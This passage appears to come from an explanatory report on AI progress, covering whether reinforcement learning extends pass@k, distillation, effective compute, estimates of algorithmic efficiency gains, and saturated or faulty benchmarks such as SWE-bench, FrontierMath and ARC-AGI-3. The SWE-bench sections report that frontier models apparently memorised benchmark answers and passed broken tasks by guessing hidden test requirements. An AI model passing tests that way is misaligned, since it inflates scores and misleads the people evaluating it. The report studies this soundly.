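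Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that include images. Trained models scored higher when k was small, but base models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. During another training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. The team concluded that current training helps models find solutions in fewer attempts, but that the base model could already produce those solutions.

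With so many attempts, a model might guess some answers correctly. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The overall pattern was the same in programming, where a program is unlikely to pass a whole set of tests by luck.

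A harder problem is deciding how many attempts to allow. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even tokens picked at random would eventually spell out a correct solution. With unlimited attempts, every model's maximum on checkable problems would be close to 100%, and the idea of a maximum would be useless. The maximum therefore has to mean the best score within a number of attempts that someone could realistically run. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from one in a billion to one in ten, the model has in practice gained the ability to solve it, even though the base model could in theory have done so.

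#### Why failed problems teach so little

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary training might not extend a model's reach. In GRPO, a widely used learning rule, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem, and each attempt receives an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + a tiny constant)

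If one of eight attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, so training reinforces whatever the successful attempt did. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts will fail all eight about 92% of the time. The model therefore usually learns nothing from the hardest problems, which could add the most to what it can solve.

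Making 32 attempts at the same problem during training lowers the chance that all of them fail to 72%. This is the idea behind BroRL, which *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes as a way to find more successful solutions during training. When Yue and colleagues increased the attempts per problem from 8 to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k. They left open whether much more training would change the result.

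*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) argued that it would. According to Khatri and colleagues, the ProRL team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours, and found solution strategies beyond those of the base model. Measures such as periodic resets kept the long run stable. ScaleRL's longest run had about 3.5 times as many steps, but Khatri and colleagues tracked the average success rate, which cannot settle a dispute about pass@k.

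Researchers have also found ways to get a learning signal from problems that a model always fails. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes tasks that the starting model never solved in its allotted attempts. Training that rewarded only complete solutions failed, so the researchers first gave partial credit for each test a solution passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, under 1% of attempts succeeded, but by the end the model solved nearly all the tasks. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025), a model learned to solve a hard search task after its training included easier versions of the task.

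*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation: training a model on steps it can already do may let it complete chains of steps that it could not complete before. For example, if a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each step right half the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts. If training makes each step 95% reliable, the model succeeds on 36% of attempts.

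So reinforcement learning can extend what a model solves within a practical number of attempts, but it is unclear how often ordinary training does this.

#### The results from 2026

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared a base model with 4 billion parameters and its trained version on 120 problems from the 2022 to 2025 AIME exams. They also tested a hybrid that writes with the base model but uses the trained model's token wherever the two models' first choices differ, which happens for about 4% of tokens.

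| Attempts allowed | Base model | Trained model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The first two columns repeat the pattern from 2025: training nearly doubles the score on one attempt and makes no difference at 256 attempts. The hybrid complicates the usual reading of that pattern because it keeps most of the gain on one attempt and beats the trained model at 256, so the trained model had learned choices that also help on problems it doesn't solve by itself. The hybrid's lead over the base model at 256 attempts could be due to chance. The hybrid also runs both models for every token, so the comparison holds for equal numbers of attempts, not equal compute. Zhang and colleagues add that a finite number of attempts cannot reveal everything a model can produce, so their results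 do not show that training created solutions the base model lacked.

A practitioners' report, *What Broke & Why* (2026), gives a similar result on a smaller test. With 64 attempts, the base model solved 20 of 30 problems and the trained model solved 19. The trained model solved none of the ten problems that the base model had missed, and the team cancelled a planned longer training run. Thirty problems is a small sample, and the team notes that it did not try ProRL's method.

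However, a flat total can hide changes in both directions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through standard RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) training. Some problems that the model had failed on all 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number that it had been able to solve became ones it failed on every attempt. The pass@256 total alone therefore makes training look less able to add abilities than it is. The total is still the relevant figure for a developer choosing between two finished models, because the losses count as much as the gains.

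Most of this evidence comes from small models, but *Ring-Zero* (2026) reports on a model with a trillion parameters. Early in training, the share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose. That share then levelled off, while the model's score on a single attempt kept rising. This suggests both sides may be right about different stages of the same run. Someone who saw only the later stage would conclude that training merely makes a model more reliable.

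Even that kind of gain can matter a lot. For a user who cannot check answers, 256 attempts that include one correct answer are of little use, and the best achievable score is close to the score on one attempt. A developer who can test every program automatically can find and use the base model's rare successes. The same training run may therefore raise the best usable score for the user but not for the developer.

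### Distillation

Distillation also lowers the cost of reaching a score, usually by training a smaller model on a stronger one's successful solutions. A developer gives the stronger model, the teacher, a large set of problems and collects its written solutions. The smaller model, the student, learns to predict each token of these solutions from the ones before it. After training, it works without the teacher.

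According to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026), Hinton and colleagues introduced distillation in 2015 for classifying images, training a student model to match the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher rates a picture as 90% likely to be a wolf and 9% likely to be a dog, the student also learns that wolves and dogs look alike, which it could not learn from the label "wolf" alone. Today, developers routinely train smaller open models on reasoning written by frontier models.

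Distillation gets around the problem of groups in which every attempt fails. A student that would fail a problem a thousand times in a row can still learn from a correct solution by comparing its prediction with the teacher's at every token. But a model that can write the solution must already exist. The teacher's developer has already paid for the search, and the cost of training the student usually leaves that expense out. This is why a cheap copy tends to follow an advance and can't easily come before it. On a chart of the price of reaching a given score, the teacher is the first point and the student is a later, cheaper one.

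Distillation can extend what the student model can solve, as well as make it more efficient. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model. Its pass@k was clearly higher than its base model's at every number of attempts they tried, whereas reinforcement learning had helped only when attempts were few. But the student's new abilities came from a teacher that already existed.

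Cai and colleagues combined the two methods. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models and three mathematics tests, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the starting models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by an average of 0.5 points, but its effect varied widely. It raised one model's score from 12.2% to 36.7% on one AIME exam and lowered another model's from 53.3% to 36.7% on a different one.

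After the combined training, the models solved 226 of the 538 cases they had failed before, but failed 38 they had previously been able to solve. The main comparison does not include a model that received the teacher's solutions without further reinforcement learning, so it is hard to say how much each part contributed. The starting scores are also surprisingly low. Cai and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 20% of MATH500 problems on one attempt, while Zhang and colleagues measured 76% for the base version of that model on the same test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to finish an answer or put it in the expected form.

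#### Students that surpass their teachers

Experiments show that students sometimes outperform their teachers, so distillation may do more than spread existing abilities. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), a student with 8 billion parameters averaged 76.1% on six tests, while its 30-billion-parameter teacher averaged 73.8%. The same student scored below the teacher when trained with standard on-policy distillation, in which the teacher gives guidance on the student's own attempts. Smaller students beat their teachers on individual tests but not on average.

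These are scores on one attempt, so the student may have become more reliable without being able to solve anything the teacher couldn't. The teacher was also a mid-sized model, not the best in existence, so a student can overtake it and still be far from the record score.

A teacher can also be useful without being stronger than its student. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* cites work from 2018 in which a student made better predictions on new data than a teacher with exactly the same design. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that weaker teachers can improve stronger students during pre-training, the first large stage of training, and that making the teacher stronger sometimes makes the student worse. For developers at the frontier, the best available teacher is often a previous-generation model that is smaller or was trained with less compute. Distillation from such a teacher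 may help to build a model that sets a new record, but the student's greater size or longer training also contributes, so the record can't be attributed to distillation alone.

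## When does a saving in compute raise the best achievable performance?

A developer that learns to train last year's best model with a tenth of the compute can either build the same model again and keep the money, or spend last year's full budget using the better method and hope for a better model. The strongest case for treating efficiency gains as capability gains relies on the second option. Anson Ho of Epoch AI makes this case in his February 2026 essay *The Least Understood Driver of AI*.

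Ho draws capability as a line that rises with training compute. A better algorithm or better data shifts the line to the left, so a developer using the same amount of compute as before reaches a higher level of capability. The old method would have needed more compute to reach that level, by the same factor as the saving. The term "effective compute" reflects this equivalence. In this picture, a method that is ten times as efficient raises capability as much as using ten times as many chips would.

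In symbols, if P(C) is the performance that the old method reaches with training compute C, and m is the new method's compute multiplier, then

new performance = P(m × C)

Like the sideways shift in the example of Systems 1 and 2, this shift would change nothing for a developer with unlimited compute. But it lets a developer with a limited training budget train a new model that may score higher than the old one, no matter how much compute a user devotes to running either.

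### Four conditions

A saving in compute raises the best achievable performance if the method still saves compute in the largest training runs, the developer uses the saved compute for further training, more compute still improves performance at that scale, and the method does not work by copying a stronger model.

Suppose a laboratory can reach a score of 60 on its budget, and ten times the compute would add 5 points. Then someone finds a method that matches the scores of earlier, smaller models with a tenth of the compute they used.

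| What happens next | Best score |
|---|---|
| All four conditions hold | 65 |
| The method saves nothing in runs as large as this laboratory's | 60 |
| The laboratory cuts its training budget tenfold | 60 |
| Scores have stopped rising with compute | 60 |
| The method copies the laboratory's own 60-point model | about 60 |

The first two conditions can also hold in part. If m is the multiplier at the laboratory's scale and b is the share of the old budget it still spends, the gain is 5 × log₁₀(m × b) points. With a multiplier of 10, a laboratory that halves its budget gains 3.5 points instead of 5. If it keeps its full budget but the multiplier shrinks to 3 at large scale, the gain is 2.4 points, and if the multiplier grows to 30, the gain is 7.4.

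Copying needs a separate condition because it can save an enormous amount of compute without raising the best achievable performance. Ho mentions DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the teacher's own. He explains that if the largest run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations), distillation lets a smaller run match its result but does not improve the result of another 10²⁵ FLOP run. The "about" in the table allows for students that slightly surpass their teachers.

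### Savings that grow with scale

Many methods that save compute in small tests do less well at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale" (quoted by Ho). But the biggest savings of the past decade seem to have grown with scale.

The evidence comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), some of whom also wrote *The Price of Progress*. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they tried to explain an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team took a small modern language model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements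 reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Their savings also overlapped, so together they reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9, rather than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate savings.

The team then trained LSTM networks, the standard design for language before 2017, and Transformers, the basis of today's language models, at several sizes. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher accuracy that took larger models.

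If the gap keeps widening at that rate, it reaches a factor of 352 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. A second change also mattered more in larger runs. Developers had been following Kaplan scaling, a rule that put too much of their compute into bigger models and too little into more training text. Its replacement, Chinchilla scaling, saved another factor of 3.7, and everything else the team counted saved a factor of 2.6. The combined saving is a factor of about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total saving might be only a factor of 20.

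The 88% applies to what the team calls 2023 compute levels, which are far below those of the largest training runs. A summary of an earlier version, from the team's laboratory, MIT FutureTech, gave 91% at a "2025 compute frontier" of 2 × 10²³ FLOP. In both cases the "compute frontier" is a trend line through notable models, not the largest model of its day. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, which is hundreds of times the 2025 level and thousands of times the 2023 level. According to Ho, the LSTM runs in the experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure extends the measured lines more than a hundred-thousandfold. He gives the result a good deal of weight but would like to see the experiment repeated at larger scales.

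In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) reports similar work by a University of Chicago group. The group added improvements to a 165-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2. Three improvements that should help at any size, including a better way to encode word order, together reduced training compute by a factor of 3.5. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, saved no training compute at this size, although developers of much larger models later adopted it. The group took its figure for the Transformer itself, a saving of 10 to 50 times at large scale, from earlier research. Because the group tested only one model size, it relied largely on that research to decide which methods depend on scale.

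Josephson also gives an example from near the frontier. DeepSeek-V3's final training run took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. So large savings are possible in large runs. But the comparison is between two companies, and some researchers think Meta's model was unusually wasteful.

The history therefore gives some reason to expect that the first condition will be met. If the most important methods save more in larger runs, the developer using the most compute gets the largest multiplier, and a small test understates how much that developer will save.

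#### Old inventions that look like new progress

A multiplier that grows with scale can also make progress in methods look faster than it is. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives a hypothetical example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). In his example, the Transformer beats the LSTM by some factor at the scale of 2018 and by ten times that factor at the scale of 2025, though developers have only bought more chips and invented nothing new in between. A study that uses the LSTM as its baseline would still report a tenfold improvement in algorithms over those seven years.

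Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues make the same point with a series of Transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year as they get larger, but they stay twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers. A laboratory that already uses Transformers gets the 63% annual gain over LSTMs only by increasing its compute.

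One reader of Byrnes's essay doubted that the 2024 study had made this mistake, because its data include large and small models from the same years, which should in principle separate the effects of time and scale. But the reader conceded that time and compute rise together so closely in those data that the results are very noisy. Ho, who led the study, now thinks that such statistical estimates tend to assume that efficiency gains do not depend on scale.

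### Do developers spend the savings, and does the spending still work?

Leading developers have so far put the compute they saved into further training. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote that efficiency gains "end up entirely devoted to training smarter models", limited only by the company's money. Amodei is describing his own industry, but the evidence supports his claim. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. If developers had kept their savings instead of reinvesting them, training compute would have stayed flat or fallen.

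Whether more compute still improves performance is harder to establish. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared training compute with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, accounting for release period and developer. Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a right answer by about 2.2 (a rise of 0.79 in log-odds). That lifts a score of 50% to 69% and a score of 90% to 95%, so the 5 points in the worked example are about right for a model that already scores around 90%.

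In the same data, methods shared across the industry became 7.5 times more efficient between early 2023 and late 2024. For a developer that kept its budget fixed, a saving of that size would raise a 50% score to about 67%, which supports Ho's argument.

However, the developers who set the records also greatly increased their compute. The best model in the last period, GPT-4.5, used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute as the best in the first, Llama 2 70B. On a logarithmic scale, that increase is about four times as large as the 7.5-fold improvement in methods. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to compute. Far below the frontier, they found the reverse. The least compute that a major developer used to reach a low score, 15% after adjustment for lucky guesses, fell by a factor of 50, and by almost 8,000 when they included smaller developers. Using those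 two figures to estimate the frontier's rate of improvement would greatly overstate how much the best model gained from better methods.

The 80% to 90% figure need not hold generally, because it comes from comparing two models. GPT-4.5 also needed more compute for its score than expected from OpenAI's other models. If the record holder had been more efficient, the share attributed to compute would have been smaller. The analysis also assumes that each method has the same multiplier at every scale, which the LSTM experiments contradict.

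GPT-4.5 raised doubts about the third condition too. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recalls that many people found the model disappointing when it came out in February 2025, and took it as support for reports that larger training runs no longer brought worthwhile gains. The article argues that the race to scale up isn't over. One model isn't enough to tell whether the curve has flattened or that training run was inefficient.

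However, Ho noted in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. This is what we would expect if the efficiency argument were right, and methods that help only in larger training runs could not explain it. He thinks better data is the more likely cause. Some of the gain may also have come from models using more compute on each task, which is not counted as training compute.

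### How much compute do better methods save each year?

Estimates run from about twofold to sixtyfold a year, partly because researchers are measuring different things.

The best-known figure, a threefold saving in compute, comes from the 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. It is now mostly of historical interest because the data end in 2023 and cover only pre-training, and the study measures performance as accuracy in predicting text. The estimate therefore excludes the later training that made reasoning models possible.

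A newer Epoch AI study tries to get around the short life of individual benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale with the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0% to 100%. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty. The formula lets researchers compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark, and then estimate how much less compute later models needed to reach the same C.

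*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a simpler method. For each level on a combined index of benchmarks, Scher found the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them, and drew a line through those models. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on his weighted average.

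| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pre-training compute for a given accuracy in predicting text, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times (1.5 to 64) |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | The combined effect of known innovations over the same years, relative to an LSTM | 2.1 times |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared improvements at a given MMLU-Pro score, early 2023 to late 2024 | about 3.5 times |
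| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Training compute for a given capability across many benchmarks | 6 times (2 to 50), 10 times (2 to 400) or 20 times (7 to 40), depending on the method |
| Scher | The least training compute that reaches a given capability, 2023 to 2025 | 16 or 60 times |

The yearly rate for Mertens and colleagues is their 7.5-fold gain annualized over about 19 months, the time between the midpoints of their first and last periods.

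The ranges matter more than the central figures. As a check, Ho, Denain and colleagues used a method much like Scher's, which produced the estimate of 10 times, with a range from 2 to 400. They consider this estimate unreliable because it is based on so few data points. Scher replies that their preferred method draws a crucial number from only 12 models, all versions of Llama.

Ho's own example shows how such lines can mislead. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold saving every month would compound to 5¹², or more than 240 million-fold, in a year. Nobody believes methods improved at that rate. xAI had probably just used a lot of compute for the result it got.

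#### Catching up with wasteful models

A critic argued that the lines in Scher's estimate depended mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Saving compute relative to such a model is easy, so a line that starts from one exaggerates the field's progress.

Scher reran the analysis without the two models. His weighted average fell from 57 to 44 times a year, and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted that the original claim was wrong, but was still concerned that removing two models lowered the average so much, and that the yearly saving ranged from 2 times to about 30,000 times across capability levels. The critic also suspected that newer models look efficient for other reasons. Their developers may have tuned them to the benchmarks, and reasoning models replace some training compute with compute when they are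 used. Both still agreed that threefold is too low an estimate for catch-up progress.

Scher says he measures catch-up rather than progress at the frontier. He includes distilled models because someone who wants to match an existing model is free to copy it. That is sensible for a study of how capabilities spread, but it means that his figure does not meet the fourth condition. If every saving in the table met all four conditions, the laboratory in the worked example would gain 2.4 points from a threefold saving, 6 from a 16-fold saving and 8.9 from a 60-fold saving. Nobody knows how much of the last two gains would remain without the copying.

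Ho's best guess is that efficiency across all stages of training improves tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50, though he calls the evidence shoddy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2 to 6 times a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, gives 3 to 60. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies a threefold gain from algorithms by 1.5 for better hardware and 2.5 for higher investment, and rounds the result down to a tenfold yearly rise in effective compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds that existing estimates of efficiency progress vary by an order of magnitude, more than estimates of any other quantity in his model of automated AI research.

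### One multiplier or two?

Ho admits that his picture is too simple in one respect, because it assumes that the old and new lines are parallel. If they are not, the saving varies with the level of performance, and no single figure describes it. He had raised the problem two years earlier in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024). The saving can be measured as the compute new methods save at the old level of performance, or as the extra compute old methods would need to reach the new level, and people often treat these as the same number.

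Suppose two methods both score 40 with one unit of compute. The old one gains 5 points with each tenfold increase and the new one gains 10. With 100 units, the old method scores 50 and the new one 60.

- The new method needs only 10 units to score 50, so it saves a factor of 10.
- The old method would need 10,000 units to score 60, which is 100 times the budget.

The new method adds 10 points, but someone who knew only the tenfold saving, and that tenfold compute used to add 5 points, would expect it to add 5. Efficiency figures can therefore understate a gain in capability as well as overstate it.

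Studies of catch-up progress measure the first kind of saving, because both models exist and anyone can compare them. The second kind shows how far the new method has gone beyond the old, but measuring it would require training an outdated design with an enormous amount of compute, and nobody has much reason to pay for that. Ho knows of little reliable evidence on the difference between the two kinds of saving.

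Now suppose the old method levels off at 55. The new method still needs only a tenth of the compute to reach a score of 50. But the old method never reaches 60, so the multiplier at that score is infinite. In such cases effective compute is no longer a useful idea, because no amount of compute would let the old method match the new one.

The answer also depends on which performance level and which measure a researcher picks. Ho reports that in image classification, the estimated time for the required compute to halve can differ by a factor of ten between accuracy thresholds. Between 2020 and 2022, prediction errors fell steadily, but the amount of text a model could take in at once grew little until a faster way of computing attention arrived around 2022.

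### Changes that are hard to count as savings

Byrnes thinks much of the progress in language models should not be counted as efficiency gains. He includes here training on human preferences (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF), long reasoning before an answer and the training that makes it work, the ability to handle images and sound, and tools and interfaces. He also excludes techniques for handling very long texts, which he considers important but cannot quantify.

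He considers the remaining savings modest. He guesses that, apart from the Transformer and the correction to Kaplan scaling, better learning algorithms have cut the compute needed about tenfold since 2018, or some 30% a year. Engineers also make savings by adapting training to particular chips, but he expects these to run out because chip utilization cannot exceed 100%.

Amodei's estimate is much higher, at about fourfold a year. Byrnes suspects that it counts some gains twice. For example, a company's chips might do useful work 60% of the time, then only 40% after it buys more chips and the connections between them become a bottleneck. If engineers bring the figure back to 60%, the company could call this a 1.5-fold improvement in its methods, but anyone who has also counted the new chips at full value would be adding the same gain again. This is Byrnes's best attempt to make sense of a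 short passage, and he notes that Amodei knows far more about training language models than he does.

He checks his account against nanochat, a small model that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built to match GPT-2. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and nanochat cost $73, roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests how the savings might divide:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
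| Cheaper hardware | 6 |
| Better learning algorithms | 5 |
| Optimisations for the hardware and set-up | 2.5 |
| Better training data | 8 |
| All four multiplied | 600 |

He chose these factors to be plausible and to give the right total, so the check shows only that his account is possible. Without the hardware, the remaining hundredfold saving is about 1.9 times a year over seven years. The nanochat result is purely a case of catching up. It shows how cheaply one can now reach the 2019 level, where methods that favour large runs have little effect, and has no bearing on the best model anyone can build.

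Data is the largest factor in the table, and other writers give it even more weight. Millidge (2025) makes the claim in his essay's title, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested it by comparing GPT-2's model design with that of a recent open model, and GPT-2's web training text with a far larger and more carefully filtered collection. On what they call a naive reading, their results suggest that better data explains most of the progress between 2019 and 2024.

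Whether better data raises the best achievable performance depends on its source. Solutions written by human experts can teach the strongest model something new, and Byrnes takes the billions of dollars companies spend on such material as a sign that they do. Text generated by a stronger model mainly helps weaker models catch up.

A reader of the essay objected to the list of exceptions, arguing that if a small model with preference training or reasoning matches a much larger one without them, these methods have saved a measurable amount of compute. Ho cites two estimates of such savings. In one, the first reasoning models gained as much on GPQA and a mathematics test as they would have from a tenfold increase in training compute. In the other, individual improvements made after pre-training were equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase.

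The objection applies to any score that the older method could also reach. But the same reader added that reinforcement learning had made advanced mathematics and independent tool use possible, both far beyond GPT-3 and GPT-4. For such tasks, there may be no larger, older model to compare against. The clearest cases are image input and tool use. A model that accepts only text cannot describe a photograph, and one without internet access cannot look up this morning's news, however much compute went into training it.

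## How does a saturated benchmark hide what the best systems can do?

When the best systems score close to a benchmark's maximum score, their scores can hardly rise further, however much the systems improve, but the cost of reaching those scores can still fall. A chart of such a benchmark will show AI getting cheaper but not better, and it will look much the same whether the best systems have stopped improving or become far more capable.

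Take a test of 200 questions with an answer key that is wrong for 10 of them. Model A fails 2% of the sound questions and Model B fails 0.2%, so B makes a tenth as many mistakes. Neither gets a mark for the faulty questions. On average they score:

- Model A: 0.95 × 0.98 = 93.1%
- Model B: 0.95 × 0.998 = 94.8%

A tenfold difference in reliability appears as a gap of 1.7 points, which is about one standard error, the typical amount by which luck moves a score on a test of this length. A tester who compared only the models' overall scores would need about 1,550 questions of this quality for the gap to be twice its own standard error. If none of the questions were faulty, about 270 would be enough.

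Suppose a third model, C, makes as many mistakes as A but costs a hundredth as much. C's advantage is obvious on a chart of price against score, while B's is too small to distinguish from noise, even though B may be the only one of the three that can finish a long job without a mistake.

Converting the scores into error rates doesn't help. The measured error rates are 6.9% and 5.2%, a ratio of 1.3 instead of 10, because the faulty questions account for most of the errors in both.

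### How low the ceilings were

Three audits in 2026 found far more than 5% of faulty questions in tests that developers used to compare their best models.

The first was of SWE-bench Verified, the software-repair test that also appears in the price studies. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test were limiting it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 of the 500 problems, the ones that the company's o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems. If no model could solve those, the highest possible score would be about 84%, close to the 80.9% already reached.

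Many of the faults were in tests that check for something missing from the task description. In one case, a working solution fails if its function isn't named `get_annotation`. In another, the tests check three repairs, although the task describes only one.

GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One requires an `edit_only` parameter that the task does not explicitly specify, but the model's reasoning included roughly when that parameter was added to the software. All the frontier models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original repairs or details of the task descriptions, which suggests that this material was in their training data. Because faulty tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, we can't tell from a score of 80.9% how well the best model repairs unfamiliar software.

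OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Frontier models' scores on the test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, based on an AI-assisted review that found 200 broken tasks and a panel of engineers that found 249.

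A model can still score above 70% by passing broken tasks. The best model's score of 80.3% means about 587 passes, but by the lower count only 531 tasks are sound, so it must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The AI-assisted review found only about 30 tasks with tests weak enough to accept an incomplete repair. In the other cases the model presumably guessed or remembered what the hidden tests required. The same could happen on SWE-bench Verified, so 84% is only a rough guide to its ceiling, and a model could score higher.

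The third audit covered FrontierMath, a set of very hard original problems written by mathematicians. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version came out in June. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, it fixed 135 problems and dropped 12, which together make up 42% of the original 350. If all of those errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong, no model could have scored above 58% by solving the problems correctly.

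Scores rose after errors in FrontierMath were corrected, but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a repost of Epoch AI's announcements. So the faulty version could still rank models roughly in order. But a chart that combines old and new scores would show an apparent jump in ability that comes partly from the corrections.

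### The ARC-AGI series

Test designers usually respond to saturation by writing a harder test. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI, has done so twice. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task running o3 on the first version, a set of visual puzzles. Once several systems can solve nearly all of those puzzles, researchers can use them only to find out how little a solution can cost.

The third version, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve every game, but the best frontier model at launch scored 0.50%.

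Scores then rose quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the same rules. A chart of falling costs on the benchmark's first version would not have shown this progress, because the new abilities only matter in games that version does not contain.

#### One model, two harnesses

Astra's result depended heavily on the harness. With the foundation's Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed to keep its hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long games so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort, shown here with costs rounded to the nearest $100.

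| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The Standard scores span 45 points, while the Adapter scores span about 3. The Standard results show that how many games Astra can solve with less help depends on reasoning. The Adapter results alone would suggest that reasoning mainly saves money, because going from no reasoning to the maximum adds only 1.9 points but cuts the cost by 26%. The 99.9% score came from the third-highest setting, and its lead over the two higher settings may be luck when scores are this close to the ceiling.

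The Standard results can also mislead, because the maximum they suggest is for the model and the Standard harness together. On ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a model's score typically levels off as its thinking time increases. Astra scores 54.8%, 59.3% and 62.7% at its three highest settings, which suggests a maximum somewhere in the 60s, yet the same model completes nearly everything in the other harness.

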